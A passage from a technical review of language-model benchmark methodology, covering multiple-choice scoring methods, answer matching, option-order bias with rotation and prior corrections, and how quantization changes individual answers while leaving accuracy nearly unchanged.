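A smaller problem with the first step is that "A" is an English word as well as an option letter, so a reply that would begin "A volcano is" counts as a choice of option A. Plain letter scoring has the same problem, because the probability of the token "A" includes replies in which it is an article. This is likely to matter more for models that write more freely.

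### Closed models and reasoning models

None of these methods works when the tester can't see the model's probabilities. When Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the moral of a fable, in *MORABLES*, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o, but only for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. They could get none for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. They sent all their requests through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so some of the developers' own APIs may have offered more. In March 2026, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* still gave inaccessible probabilities as its reason for scoring closed models on written answers.

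A list of 20 tokens is often enough for letter scoring. If at least one option letter is on the list, the highest-ranked one there is also the highest overall, because every missing token is less probable. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that the answer letters were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20 tokens. But if only one letter appears, the tester can't calculate the margin between the letters, and if none does, letter scoring is impossible.

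On a sample of 100 fables, the same researchers compared the first written token, sampled in proportion to its probability, with the most probable letter. GPT-4o scored 83.0% by the written token and 81.5% by the most probable letter, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% and 71.0%. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about 4 points per run, so the test could only have detected a large gap. The results suggest that the scoring method matters little when a capable model follows an instruction to answer with a letter.

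Even when a tester can access the letters' probabilities at the first token, they are of little use for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At the first token, the model hasn't yet worked on the problem. In the formula at the start of this section, nearly all the probability lies in terms where $r$ is long, and no single position gives the sum of those terms. To estimate the probability of C, a tester would have to run the model many times and count how often it answers C.

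A tester could instead read the letters' probabilities after one finished chain of reasoning, but by then the reasoning has usually settled the answer. Scoring the written answer is simpler and gives the result that users see. The token limit must leave room for that answer, though. In one test by Verma, Qwen3-8B's reasoning used up all 256 tokens, and it scored only 8.4% on GSM8K.

### Ranking whole statements

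Scores from written answers depend on both knowing which option is right and reporting it in the form the test requires. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tried to remove the effect of reporting by not asking models to choose an option. They tested 95 open models, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets.

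In the first of their two tests, each model saw the question and its options and had to reply with a letter. The program accepted either an isolated letter or the text of an option, and counted a reply with more than one answer as an error. For the second test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b turned each question and option into a statement. The question "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the options. The tested model read each statement without seeing the other options, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counted as its choice.

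Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so the lowest perplexity belongs to the statement with the highest average. Let $s$ be the words that all the statements share, with $n$ tokens, and let $a$ be an option with $m$ tokens at the end. The average is:

$$\frac{\log P(s) + \log P(a \mid s)}{n + m}$$

When the options are equally long, only $\log P(a \mid s)$ differs between them. The method is then the same as answer-text scoring, with the question rewritten as an unfinished sentence. It still has the known weakness that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability.

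Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size. Accuracy by statement ranking rose slowly and stayed within a fairly narrow range, and training to follow instructions hardly changed it. Small models often did better by statement ranking, but large models did much better when prompted. Prompting overtook statement ranking at a smaller model size for chat models than for base models. For most models, the average difference in perplexity between the first- and second-ranked statements was close to zero, so small changes in wording could easily reverse their order.

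Bondielli and colleagues also ran an earlier set of 51 models with ordinary option likelihood, in which the prompt contains the question and all the options, and the program scores each option as a continuation. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as the prompted ones, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). This doesn't prove the slopes are equal, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.54, so they could still differ considerably for a particular model. But the similar slopes suggest that the use of probabilities is not what separates the two methods, because ordinary option likelihood uses them too.

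Accuracy by statement ranking may level off partly because some statements can't be judged alone, whatever the model knows, whereas prompting and ordinary option likelihood both let the model compare the options. The ten datasets include ARC, where Borchmann judged that many questions can hardly be answered without the other options.

Another explanation, from Bondielli and colleagues, is that instruction training mainly improves the step from a weak preference to a definite choice. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and they say that statement ranking is not a direct measure of knowledge. The slow curve therefore doesn't show that large models know little more than small ones. Some of the rise in prompted accuracy may also come from learning to compare options and reply with a letter, rather than from new knowledge.

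The rewriting seems to be a minor source of error. Two other models judged a sample of 900 statements and found that 99% kept the meaning of the original question and option. One judge also found that all the statements for a question had the same structure in 95% of the sampled questions.

### Removing the options

Another response to the problem is to have the model write its answer without seeing any options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that the options are a flaw, because a model can use them to find the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where guessing gives about 10%. It scored 93% on a version of HellaSwag that other researchers had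 cleaned to remove such clues.

These scores show how much information the options leak, but a model that also sees the question may not use that information. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, without special training for this.

In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes a free answer. A second model then receives the question, the free answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness from scratch, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

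Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose free-form answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems, then used Scott's π to measure how well each way of grading agreed with the program, question by question. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Way of grading | Agreement with the program (π) |
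|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring without the options | 0.07 |

Access to the correct answer mattered more than the size of the grader. In 85% of the errors under multiple choice, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer on its own. Wen and colleagues' pruned model likewise could pick out the date for the Azores but no longer write it.

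The table treats correct free answers as the truth, which favours methods that grade free answers. Multiple choice measures a different and easier task, and the low π shows that it is a poor substitute for testing free answers. Chandak and colleagues accept that it reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. Whether to replace it depends on what the score is for, and users of chat models seldom supply a list of options.

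For questions with answers in words, the researchers graded free answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Small Qwen3 models used as matchers agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. Larger matchers, including DeepSeek V3, agreed with them about as well as another person would.

Switching from multiple choice to free answers also changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached 60%. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

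The method has its own sources of error:

- Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options. Keeping only those with one clear answer removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics.
- A question can have several correct answers, and a matcher that knows only one of them may reject the others.
- The human graders did not always agree, even on the questions that remained.
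- The matcher has to be a fairly recent model. Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, agreed with the human graders only about as well as multiple choice did.

Rankings stayed highly stable when the researchers changed the matcher, and they saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. Because developers would have a reason to try this, the researchers suggest also reporting scores that are harder to fool, such as multiple choice. A model that did well only under answer matching would then raise suspicion.

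## Shuffled options: the same question in a different order

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change the question or the correct answer. Models often change their answer anyway, because the score they give each letter depends partly on the option beside it and partly on the letter itself or its place in the list.

### How a letter preference changes answers

A simple model of the effect splits the logit of a letter into two parts. The first part, $c_o$, is the evidence for the option $o$. The second, $b_\ell$, is a bonus that letter $\ell$ gets whichever option it stands for:

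$$z_\ell = c_o + b_\ell$$

The bonus includes both a preference for the letter and a preference for its position, since A is normally the first option. It adds directly to an option's lead in log-probability over another option, which is the difference between the two options' logits.

Suppose a model gives the letter A a constant bonus of 0.5 and the other letters no bonus. The table shows the correct option's lead in log-probability over the highest-scoring wrong option for four invented questions.

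| Lead without the bonus | Rival at A, correct option at B | Correct option at A, rival at B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2.9, correct | 3.9, correct |
| 1.0 | 0.5, correct | 1.5, correct |
| 0.2 | −0.3, wrong | 0.7, correct |
| −0.2 | −0.7, wrong | 0.3, correct |

Only the answers to the last two questions flip, because their leads are smaller than 0.5 in either direction. On the last question, the bonus gives the model a point for an answer the evidence doesn't support. Cloe, the compressed model that chose A on 98.6% of MMLU questions, behaved as if the bonus for A were larger than almost every lead.

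### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment they moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and scored the models each time with no solved examples in the prompt. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran the same test on 11 models. The table gives accuracy in percent for five models from the two papers.

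| Model | Source | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Zheng | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zheng | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alzahrani | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Alzahrani | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | Alzahrani | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

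LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the options in their original order, but led it by 3 when every correct answer was at A. Models differ in which letter they favour, and even Llama-2-7B and its chat version favour different ones.

Zheng and colleagues summarise the effect with recall deviation (RStd in the papers). A model's recall for A is the percentage it gets right of the questions whose correct answer is A. Recall deviation is the standard deviation of the recalls for all the letters, so it is 0 when a model does equally well wherever the correct answer is. The four scores in the table have a standard deviation of 9.7 points for LLaMA-30B and 4.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that always answered A would have recalls of 100, 0, 0 and 0, and a recall deviation of 43.3. How often a model picks each letter is a simpler measure, but it also depends on how often each letter is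 correct.

To test whether the bias comes from an option's letter or its position, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the options with their letters in random order, so that the first option might be labelled C. Its recall deviation on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters are the main cause. This is less certain for other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a strong preference without letters, and when Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling of letters, the deviation changed so differently from model to model that they called the test inconclusive. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not reduce its deviation, which was 6.1 with that instruction.

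Alzahrani and colleagues were mainly interested in rankings, which they compared using Kendall's tau. Eleven models form 55 pairs. If $d$ of those pairs are in the opposite order in the second ranking, then:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{55}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Putting every correct answer at B reversed the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models and lifted Llama-2-7B Chat from tenth place to second. This gives a tau of 0.527, the value in the paper. Alzahrani and colleagues write that they rescaled tau to run from 0 to 1, but the rescaled value would be 0.76, so their published values seem to be ordinary tau. On the rescaled scale, 0.527 would mean that nearly half the pairs had changed order.

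They also shuffled the options at random in three MMLU subjects, after hand-editing questions whose options refer to each other. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, 12 pairs of models changed order, and tau was 0.564. Some of these changes are probably chance, because the three subjects together have only about 300 questions, compared with 14,042 in the test with fixed positions, and each score has a standard error of almost 3 points.

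Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answer options across all of MMLU twice and tested ten open models, with five solved examples in the prompt. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both in the original order and after a shuffle, then averaged the scores from the two shuffles. On this measure, Llama-3-70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

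This score can never be higher than the original accuracy, so it cannot show whether shuffling makes a model less accurate. Llama-3-70B Instruct lost 5.0 points on questions that went from correct to incorrect, but the score doesn't count any that went the other way. It also falls further for weak models, regardless of how sensitive they are to order. Someone guessing at random would score 25% in the original order and about 6% on this measure.

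Gupta and colleagues found the largest accuracy drops in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. Over 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which shuffling breaks. Researchers who study human tests recommend a logical order because a random one can make questions harder for weaker students, so part of the drop may come from the questions getting harder rather than from a bias toward certain letters.

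### How often the answer changes

More recent papers measure the order-flip rate, the share of questions on which a model chooses a different option when only the order of the options changes. This rate includes changes from one wrong option to another, so it is higher than the share of questions on which the model's answer switches between right and wrong.

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked four models 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and the 1,172 test questions of ARC Challenge. Each model saw every question in all its rotations. A rotation moves the last option to the top and the others down one place, so a question with four options has four rotations. An answer counts as changed if the model did not choose the same option in every rotation.

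| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU order-flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC order-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 231 of the 1,140 MMLU questions, but its recall deviation was only 2.0 because changes towards one letter were offset by changes towards others. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its recall deviation fell from 5.6 to 0.8, showing that it had little preference left for particular letters, but its order-flip rate was 53.3%, almost the same as before.

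Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks using letter scoring. They proved that, over a full set of rotations, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the order-flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the letters among the answers that changed. If the model sticks to one option on a question, that question adds one answer to every letter, so it cannot make the totals uneven. If the model answers A in every rotation, it chooses a different option each time, and all its answers to that question count toward A. Two models can therefore have the same overall bias even if one changes many answers with a slight letter preference and the other changes few with a strong one.

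Their data also support the idea that small margins cause the answer changes. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer did not, the question that changed had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. This held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order. More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and order-flip rate.

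*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that the order-flip rate grows as the number of options rises from 2 to 20, because models become less certain. At 20 options, three options held 99.9% of Qwen3-8B's probability on 83% of the questions in one test and 93% in another, so the order mostly affects which of a few leading options the model picks. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, tested five models with 1.7 to about 8 billion parameters on five tests and found that a single shuffle changed between 7.9% and 59.7% of the answers. The highest figure is for Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

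Tests with images now often rotate the options. This removes the effect of option order but not of other parts of the prompt's layout. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, rotated the options for seven models on five sets of image questions and tested 48 combinations of label style and surrounding punctuation. LLaVA-OV, an open model, went from second-lowest to first on one test when they changed from labels such as "(a)" on separate lines to labels such as "A." separated by commas. Its accuracy differed by almost 50 points between the two formats.

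### Averaging over rotations

The most direct correction is to ask the question in every rotation and average the log-probabilities of each option, not of each letter. Suppose the question is "Which metal melts at the lowest temperature?" and the options are lead, tin (the correct answer) and zinc. Suppose also that the evidence $c$ is 1.0 for tin, 0.8 for lead and −0.5 for zinc, and the letter A has a bonus of 0.5.

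In the first order, lead is at A. Its logit is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is higher than tin's 1.0, so the model gets the question wrong. The table gives the log-probabilities in all three rotations, with each option's letter in brackets.

| Option | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin (correct) | −0.95 (B) | −0.78 (C) | −0.49 (A) | −0.74 |
| Lead | −0.65 (A) | −0.98 (B) | −1.19 (C) | −0.94 |
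| Zinc | −2.45 (C) | −1.78 (A) | −2.49 (B) | −2.24 |

Tin has the highest average and leads by 0.20, exactly the difference in evidence. Every option gets each letter's bonus once, so the bonuses add the same amount to each average. The softmax sum differs between rotations but is the same for all options within one, so it cancels as well. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyJev Technical Report*, these terms do not cancel in this way when the probabilities themselves are averaged.

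The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same for every question and every option. Models also react to which options are next to each other, and rotation hardly changes that. Three options have six possible orders, which fall into two groups of three rotations. Rotating "lead, tin, zinc" never produces "zinc, tin, lead". Four options have six such groups, and ten have 362,880.

Rotation takes one model run per option for each question. For MMLU that means 56,168 runs instead of 14,042, and running all 24 orders of every question would take 337,008.

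### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a correction that takes less computation. It estimates the model's preference for each letter and divides it out. PriDe averages the same table by letter. The log-probabilities for A are −0.65, −1.78 and −0.49, which average −0.97. B and C both average −1.47. Each option has appeared once beside each letter, so the evidence for the options cancels, leaving a bonus of 0.50 for A.

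A tester can now correct the first order without running the other two. Subtracting 0.50 from the log-probability of A lowers the score for lead from −0.65 to −1.15, so tin has the highest score, at −0.95. This amounts to dividing the letter's probability by the probability the model gives that letter in advance, which these papers call the letter's prior.

The tester measures the prior on a small sample, for example 5% of the questions, and applies the average to the rest. On MMLU this takes about 16,100 runs, 15% more than normal scoring. The method assumes that the preference is similar from question to question. Zheng and colleagues found it moderately similar across subjects, but accuracy could fall slightly when they estimated it on one kind of question and applied it to a very different kind.

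### What the corrections achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested rotation on eleven open models and two classification tasks, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose and sorting posts by newsgroup. Each task had 300 items with 20 options. Reversing the list of options changed 33% of the answers on both tasks. After averaging over all 20 rotations, reversing the list changed 14% of the answers on the first task and 18% on the second. Averaging also raised every model's accuracy, by a mean of 7.2 points on the first task and 5.9 on the second.

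Their full method also divides out a letter prior, but they switched it off for this comparison, so the drop in the order-flip rate comes from rotation alone. Adding the prior raised accuracy by 1.5 points on the bank messages and 0.7 on the newsgroups. On a larger test of 46,320 decisions, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 68.0% with rotation alone to 65.0%. Their prior is the average of the model's letter probabilities over earlier questions, which goes wrong if some answers really are much more common than others.

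The gain in accuracy also depends on the number of options. On a benchmark with 2 to 6 options per question, rotation without the letter prior raised accuracy by 0.6 points across eight models, which could easily be chance.

Running each question twenty times takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues let the program stop early once the leading option is far enough ahead. On an 18-option task, it used an average of 7.3 rotations of the options and gave the same answer as it did with all 18 rotations on 98.7% of the questions. With a stricter check of the stopping threshold, the average rose to 10.6 rotations.

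Ok and colleagues compared PriDe, which uses a letter prior, with a method that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. When every correct answer was put at the same letter, accuracy varied with the choice of letter over a range of 16.7 points without correction, 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the reversed order. The order-flip rate hardly changed under PriDe but fell by about 40% with the reversed order. Only the reversed order reduced the share of model pairs that swapped places between rotations, from 15.4% to 10.6%. It also raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, so part of the fall in the order-flip rate came from models giving the same wrong answer more consistently.

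An order-flip rate of zero is easy to reach and doesn't show that the model has stopped favouring certain letters. If a program sorts the options alphabetically before it writes the prompt, the model gives the same answer for every original order, with no extra runs, but it still favours the same letters. Zhang's method, IJev, also starts from a fixed order, so its order-flip rate is zero by design. It averages over the rotations of that order, reorders the options by the result and repeats this up to 20 times. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 46.0% with IJev, 46.4% with a single average over rotations plus a letter prior, and 40.9% with no correction. With 20 options, IJev takes 400 runs per question, plus 20 to find the starting order.

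Under a stricter rule, a model gets a point only if it is right in every rotation. A model that always answers A then scores 0, while the average over rotations gives it 25% on four-option questions. But the stricter rule makes scores hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options, because a random guesser passes a two-option question 25% of the time and a four-option question once in 256. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose the average for this reason in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, a test of 230 models on 1,503 questions with images and videos.

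### Questions that cannot be shuffled

Some options refer to others. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of the list, and "Both A and B" may become false when other options move to A and B. A model may therefore be right to change its answer when the options in such a question are shuffled.

Hanna and Feng found 78 questions with options of this kind in their MMLU sample, about 7%. The option that refers to the others was the correct answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of these it was at D, so a model's errors on these questions can look like a preference for a letter. In another of their tests, GPT-4.1 mini saw one option at a time and scored each from 0 to 100, and the option with the highest score counted as its answer. It got 77.4% of the questions with correct answer D right, and 82.6% when those 41 questions were left out. The order of the options cannot affect these scores, so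 a low recall for D may mean that the questions with answer D are harder. Rotating the options separates letter preference from question difficulty, because every question then has its correct answer at every letter once. But questions with "all of the above" have to be removed or rewritten first. Alzahrani and colleagues rewrote them by hand, for only three of the 57 subjects.

### The order of the solved examples

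The order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt can also vary. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples arranged in five different orders.

| Order of the five examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35.8% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |

The best and worst scores are 34 points apart, and the standard error of each is about 1.5 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. The original order of the examples gave the lowest score. A tester who tried only that order would have concluded that the model did little better than guessing.

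Verma warns against generalising from this result. The test covers one model, one set of examples and 5 of the 120 possible orders, so it shows that a large effect is possible but not how large the effect typically is. Both high scores came from orders that begin with example 5, but two cases are too few to show that this matters. Verma does not identify a cause; the order may have changed which letter the model favoured, or how often it replied in a form the program could read.

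The letters of the example answers may affect the result. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B disfavoured C without examples and favoured it with five. Alzahrani and colleagues gave models five examples whose correct answers all had the same letter. Llama-2-7B scored 22.0% when that letter was A and 34.3% when it was D, averaged over three subjects. They report that these examples lowered every model's score by 12 to 28 points, but the baseline seems to be the score on all 57 subjects. If the three subjects are the ones they used for shuffling, Llama-2-7B scored only 29.3% on them without any examples, and most of the reported drop comes from harder questions.

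## Quantized models: equal accuracy, different answers

Quantization rounds a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, while the prompt and the scoring program stay the same. Cloe, whose weights had only three possible values, was an extreme case. Milder quantization usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so developers run a benchmark on both versions and, if the scores are close, treat the smaller model as a replacement for the original.

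Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit models with their quantized copies question by question. They found that copies scoring within a point or two of the original often got different questions right.

### Accuracy and flips under six schemes

The main experiments used five chat models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat and two sizes of the Chinese company 01.AI's Yi. The seven tests were MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, both parts of ARC, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

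Among the six quantization schemes, those using bitsandbytes or SmoothQuant round both the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. Those using GPTQ or AWQ round only the weights. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error from those it has, and AWQ reduces the rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest activations. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in points, and the percentage of questions that flipped.

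| Scheme | Llama 2 7B Chat: accuracy | Llama 2 7B Chat: flips | Llama 2 70B Chat: accuracy | Llama 2 70B Chat: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15 | −0.55 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62 | −0.24 | 3.73 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26 | −0.45 | 4.26 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50 | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65 | −0.78 | 5.65 |

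SmoothQuant's 13.62% flip rate on MMLU is the highest in the main results and amounts to about 1,900 of the test's 14,042 questions. Across all seven tests, most accuracy changes were below one point, and the largest was a 2.9-point drop on LAMBADA.

The 8-bit GPTQ copies flipped at most 1.4% of the MMLU questions for any of the five models, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain flip rates of 4 to 11% in the same software. SmoothQuant ran in different software, which may have caused some of its flips.

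Quantization sometimes reduced accuracy. The main tables leave out SmoothQuant for the Yi models, but another table shows that it changed 36.4% of Yi-34B's correct answers on MMLU. Even if every wrong answer that changed had become right, the model would have lost 13 points. The base version of Llama 2 7B lost 8 points under SmoothQuant and flipped on 28.5% of the questions. The finding that accuracy holds while answers change applies to quantization that works reasonably well.

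Answers flipped more often on harder tests. Under the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme, the flip rate was 5.7 to 10.9% on MMLU and 3.8 to 6.7% on PIQA. (The paper's text gives 8 to 16% for MMLU, which includes changes from one wrong option to another.) Flips were most common in written answers to mathematics problems. Command R+, a large model from Cohere, scored 69.5% on GSM8K both at 16 bits and in the 8-bit bitsandbytes version, but the verdicts differed on 164 of the 1,319 problems (12.4%). Since the scores were equal, 82 correct answers became wrong and 82 wrong answers became correct.

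### The balance on 1,000 questions

Let $L$ be the share of questions a model loses, from right to wrong, and $G$ the share it gains. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), a paper on quantizing models that read images, sets out the relation:

$$\text{flip rate} = L + G, \qquad \text{accuracy change} = G - L$$

The flip rate and the accuracy change therefore determine $L$ and $G$. Llama 2 70B Chat under the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme had a flip rate of 5.65% and an accuracy change of −0.78 points, so it lost 3.2% of the questions and gained 2.4%. On 1,000 questions, that is 32 lost and 24 gained.

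The two accuracies, 63.17% and 62.39%, barely constrain the flip rate. It could have been as low as 0.78%, if the quantized model had got none of the original's wrong answers right, or as high as 74.4%, if it had got all of them right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that equal accuracy cannot guarantee the same verdict on each question.

This close balance between gains and losses is surprising, because the original model had more right answers to lose (632 of 1,000) than wrong ones to correct (368). Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. If 5% of all answers changed and the new choices were random, the model would lose about 32 right answers and gain about 6 from the 18 changed wrong ones, so accuracy would fall by 2.6 points.

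The first reason accuracy fell by only 0.8 points is that wrong answers change more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that this scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its 368 wrong ones, or 49. If a third of those 49 had changed to the correct option, the model would have gained 16 right answers, and its accuracy would still have fallen by 1.6 points overall.

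It also landed on the correct option more often than that, in 24 of the 49 cases, because the remaining options are not equally likely. When a model picks a wrong option by a narrow margin, it often ranks the correct one second, and a small disturbance is most likely to swap the top two. The same calculation for all five models, from the paper's tables, gives these numbers per 1,000 MMLU questions.

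| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong option | Changed wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61 | 46 | 60 | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 47 | 34 | 45 | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 32 | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| Yi-6B Chat | 65 | 44 | 45 | 50% |
| Yi-34B Chat | 45 | 29 | 19 | 60% |

Right answers are more stable because they have larger margins, meaning larger gaps in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B Chat's margin averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The other four models show the same pattern, and answers changed mostly where the margin was low. This fits the earlier finding that most flips occur on questions where the original model gives its top choice a probability below 0.7.

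Margins from different tests are not comparable, though. On HellaSwag, where the program scores the text of the options instead of their letters, the same model's average margins were only 0.112 and 0.044, yet its answers flipped half as often as on MMLU.

Gains and losses tend to balance, but not always. The 4-bit version of Command R+ scored 50.3% on GSM8K, 19 points below the original. Quantization changed the answers to 25.5% of the problems from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right.

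Counting losses and gains is also a more sensitive test of whether accuracy changed. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. The largest drop at any precision was 3.1 points, and the paper concludes that a standard evaluation would flag none of the models because the confidence intervals of the original and quantized scores overlap. But checking for overlap is a weak test when both versions answer the same questions.

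Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.78 points lower on MMLU after quantization. Each of the two scores has a 95% interval of about 0.8 points either way, so the intervals overlap. But the quantized model got about 451 questions wrong that the original got right, and about 342 right that the original got wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a difference of 109 would be almost four standard errors from zero, so the drop is small but real.

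Perplexity, the other common check on a compressed model, can also stay the same when the model's predictions change, because lower probabilities on some tokens can cancel higher ones on others. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B Chat. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia texts was 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of positions where its top token matched the text fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

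### The condition for a swap

A token keeps first place as long as no other token gains more ground on it than the gap between them. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, state this as a theorem. Let $z_a$ be the logit of the top token $a$ in the original model, and $\Delta z_a$ the amount by which quantization shifts it. Token $a$ stays first exactly when

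$$z_a - z_j > \Delta z_j - \Delta z_a \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

Token $a$ ranks above token $j$ in the quantized model when $z_a + \Delta z_a > z_j + \Delta z_j$, and rearranging this inequality gives the condition. A set of $K$ tokens stays the top $K$ if the inequality holds for every token $a$ in the set and every token $j$ outside it.

In the invented question from earlier, C's logit was 0.22 above A's. If quantization lowers C's logit by 0.10 and raises A's by 0.15, A gains 0.25 on C and overtakes it. The theorem assumes that the original model has a single top token, so it doesn't cover exact ties.

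In a real model, the shifts can change many top tokens while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. Each group of 16 weights shares a scale, and the format stores each weight as plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02.

After quantization, MMLU accuracy went from 80.77% to 80.34%. Across six benchmarks, the average score fell by 0.43 points, mostly because the WinoGrande score fell by 2.4 points. Two of the six scores rose slightly. But given the same text, the original and quantized models had different most probable next tokens at 10.7% of positions in web pages, 12.7% in Wikipedia articles and 8.3% in worked solutions to GSM8K problems.

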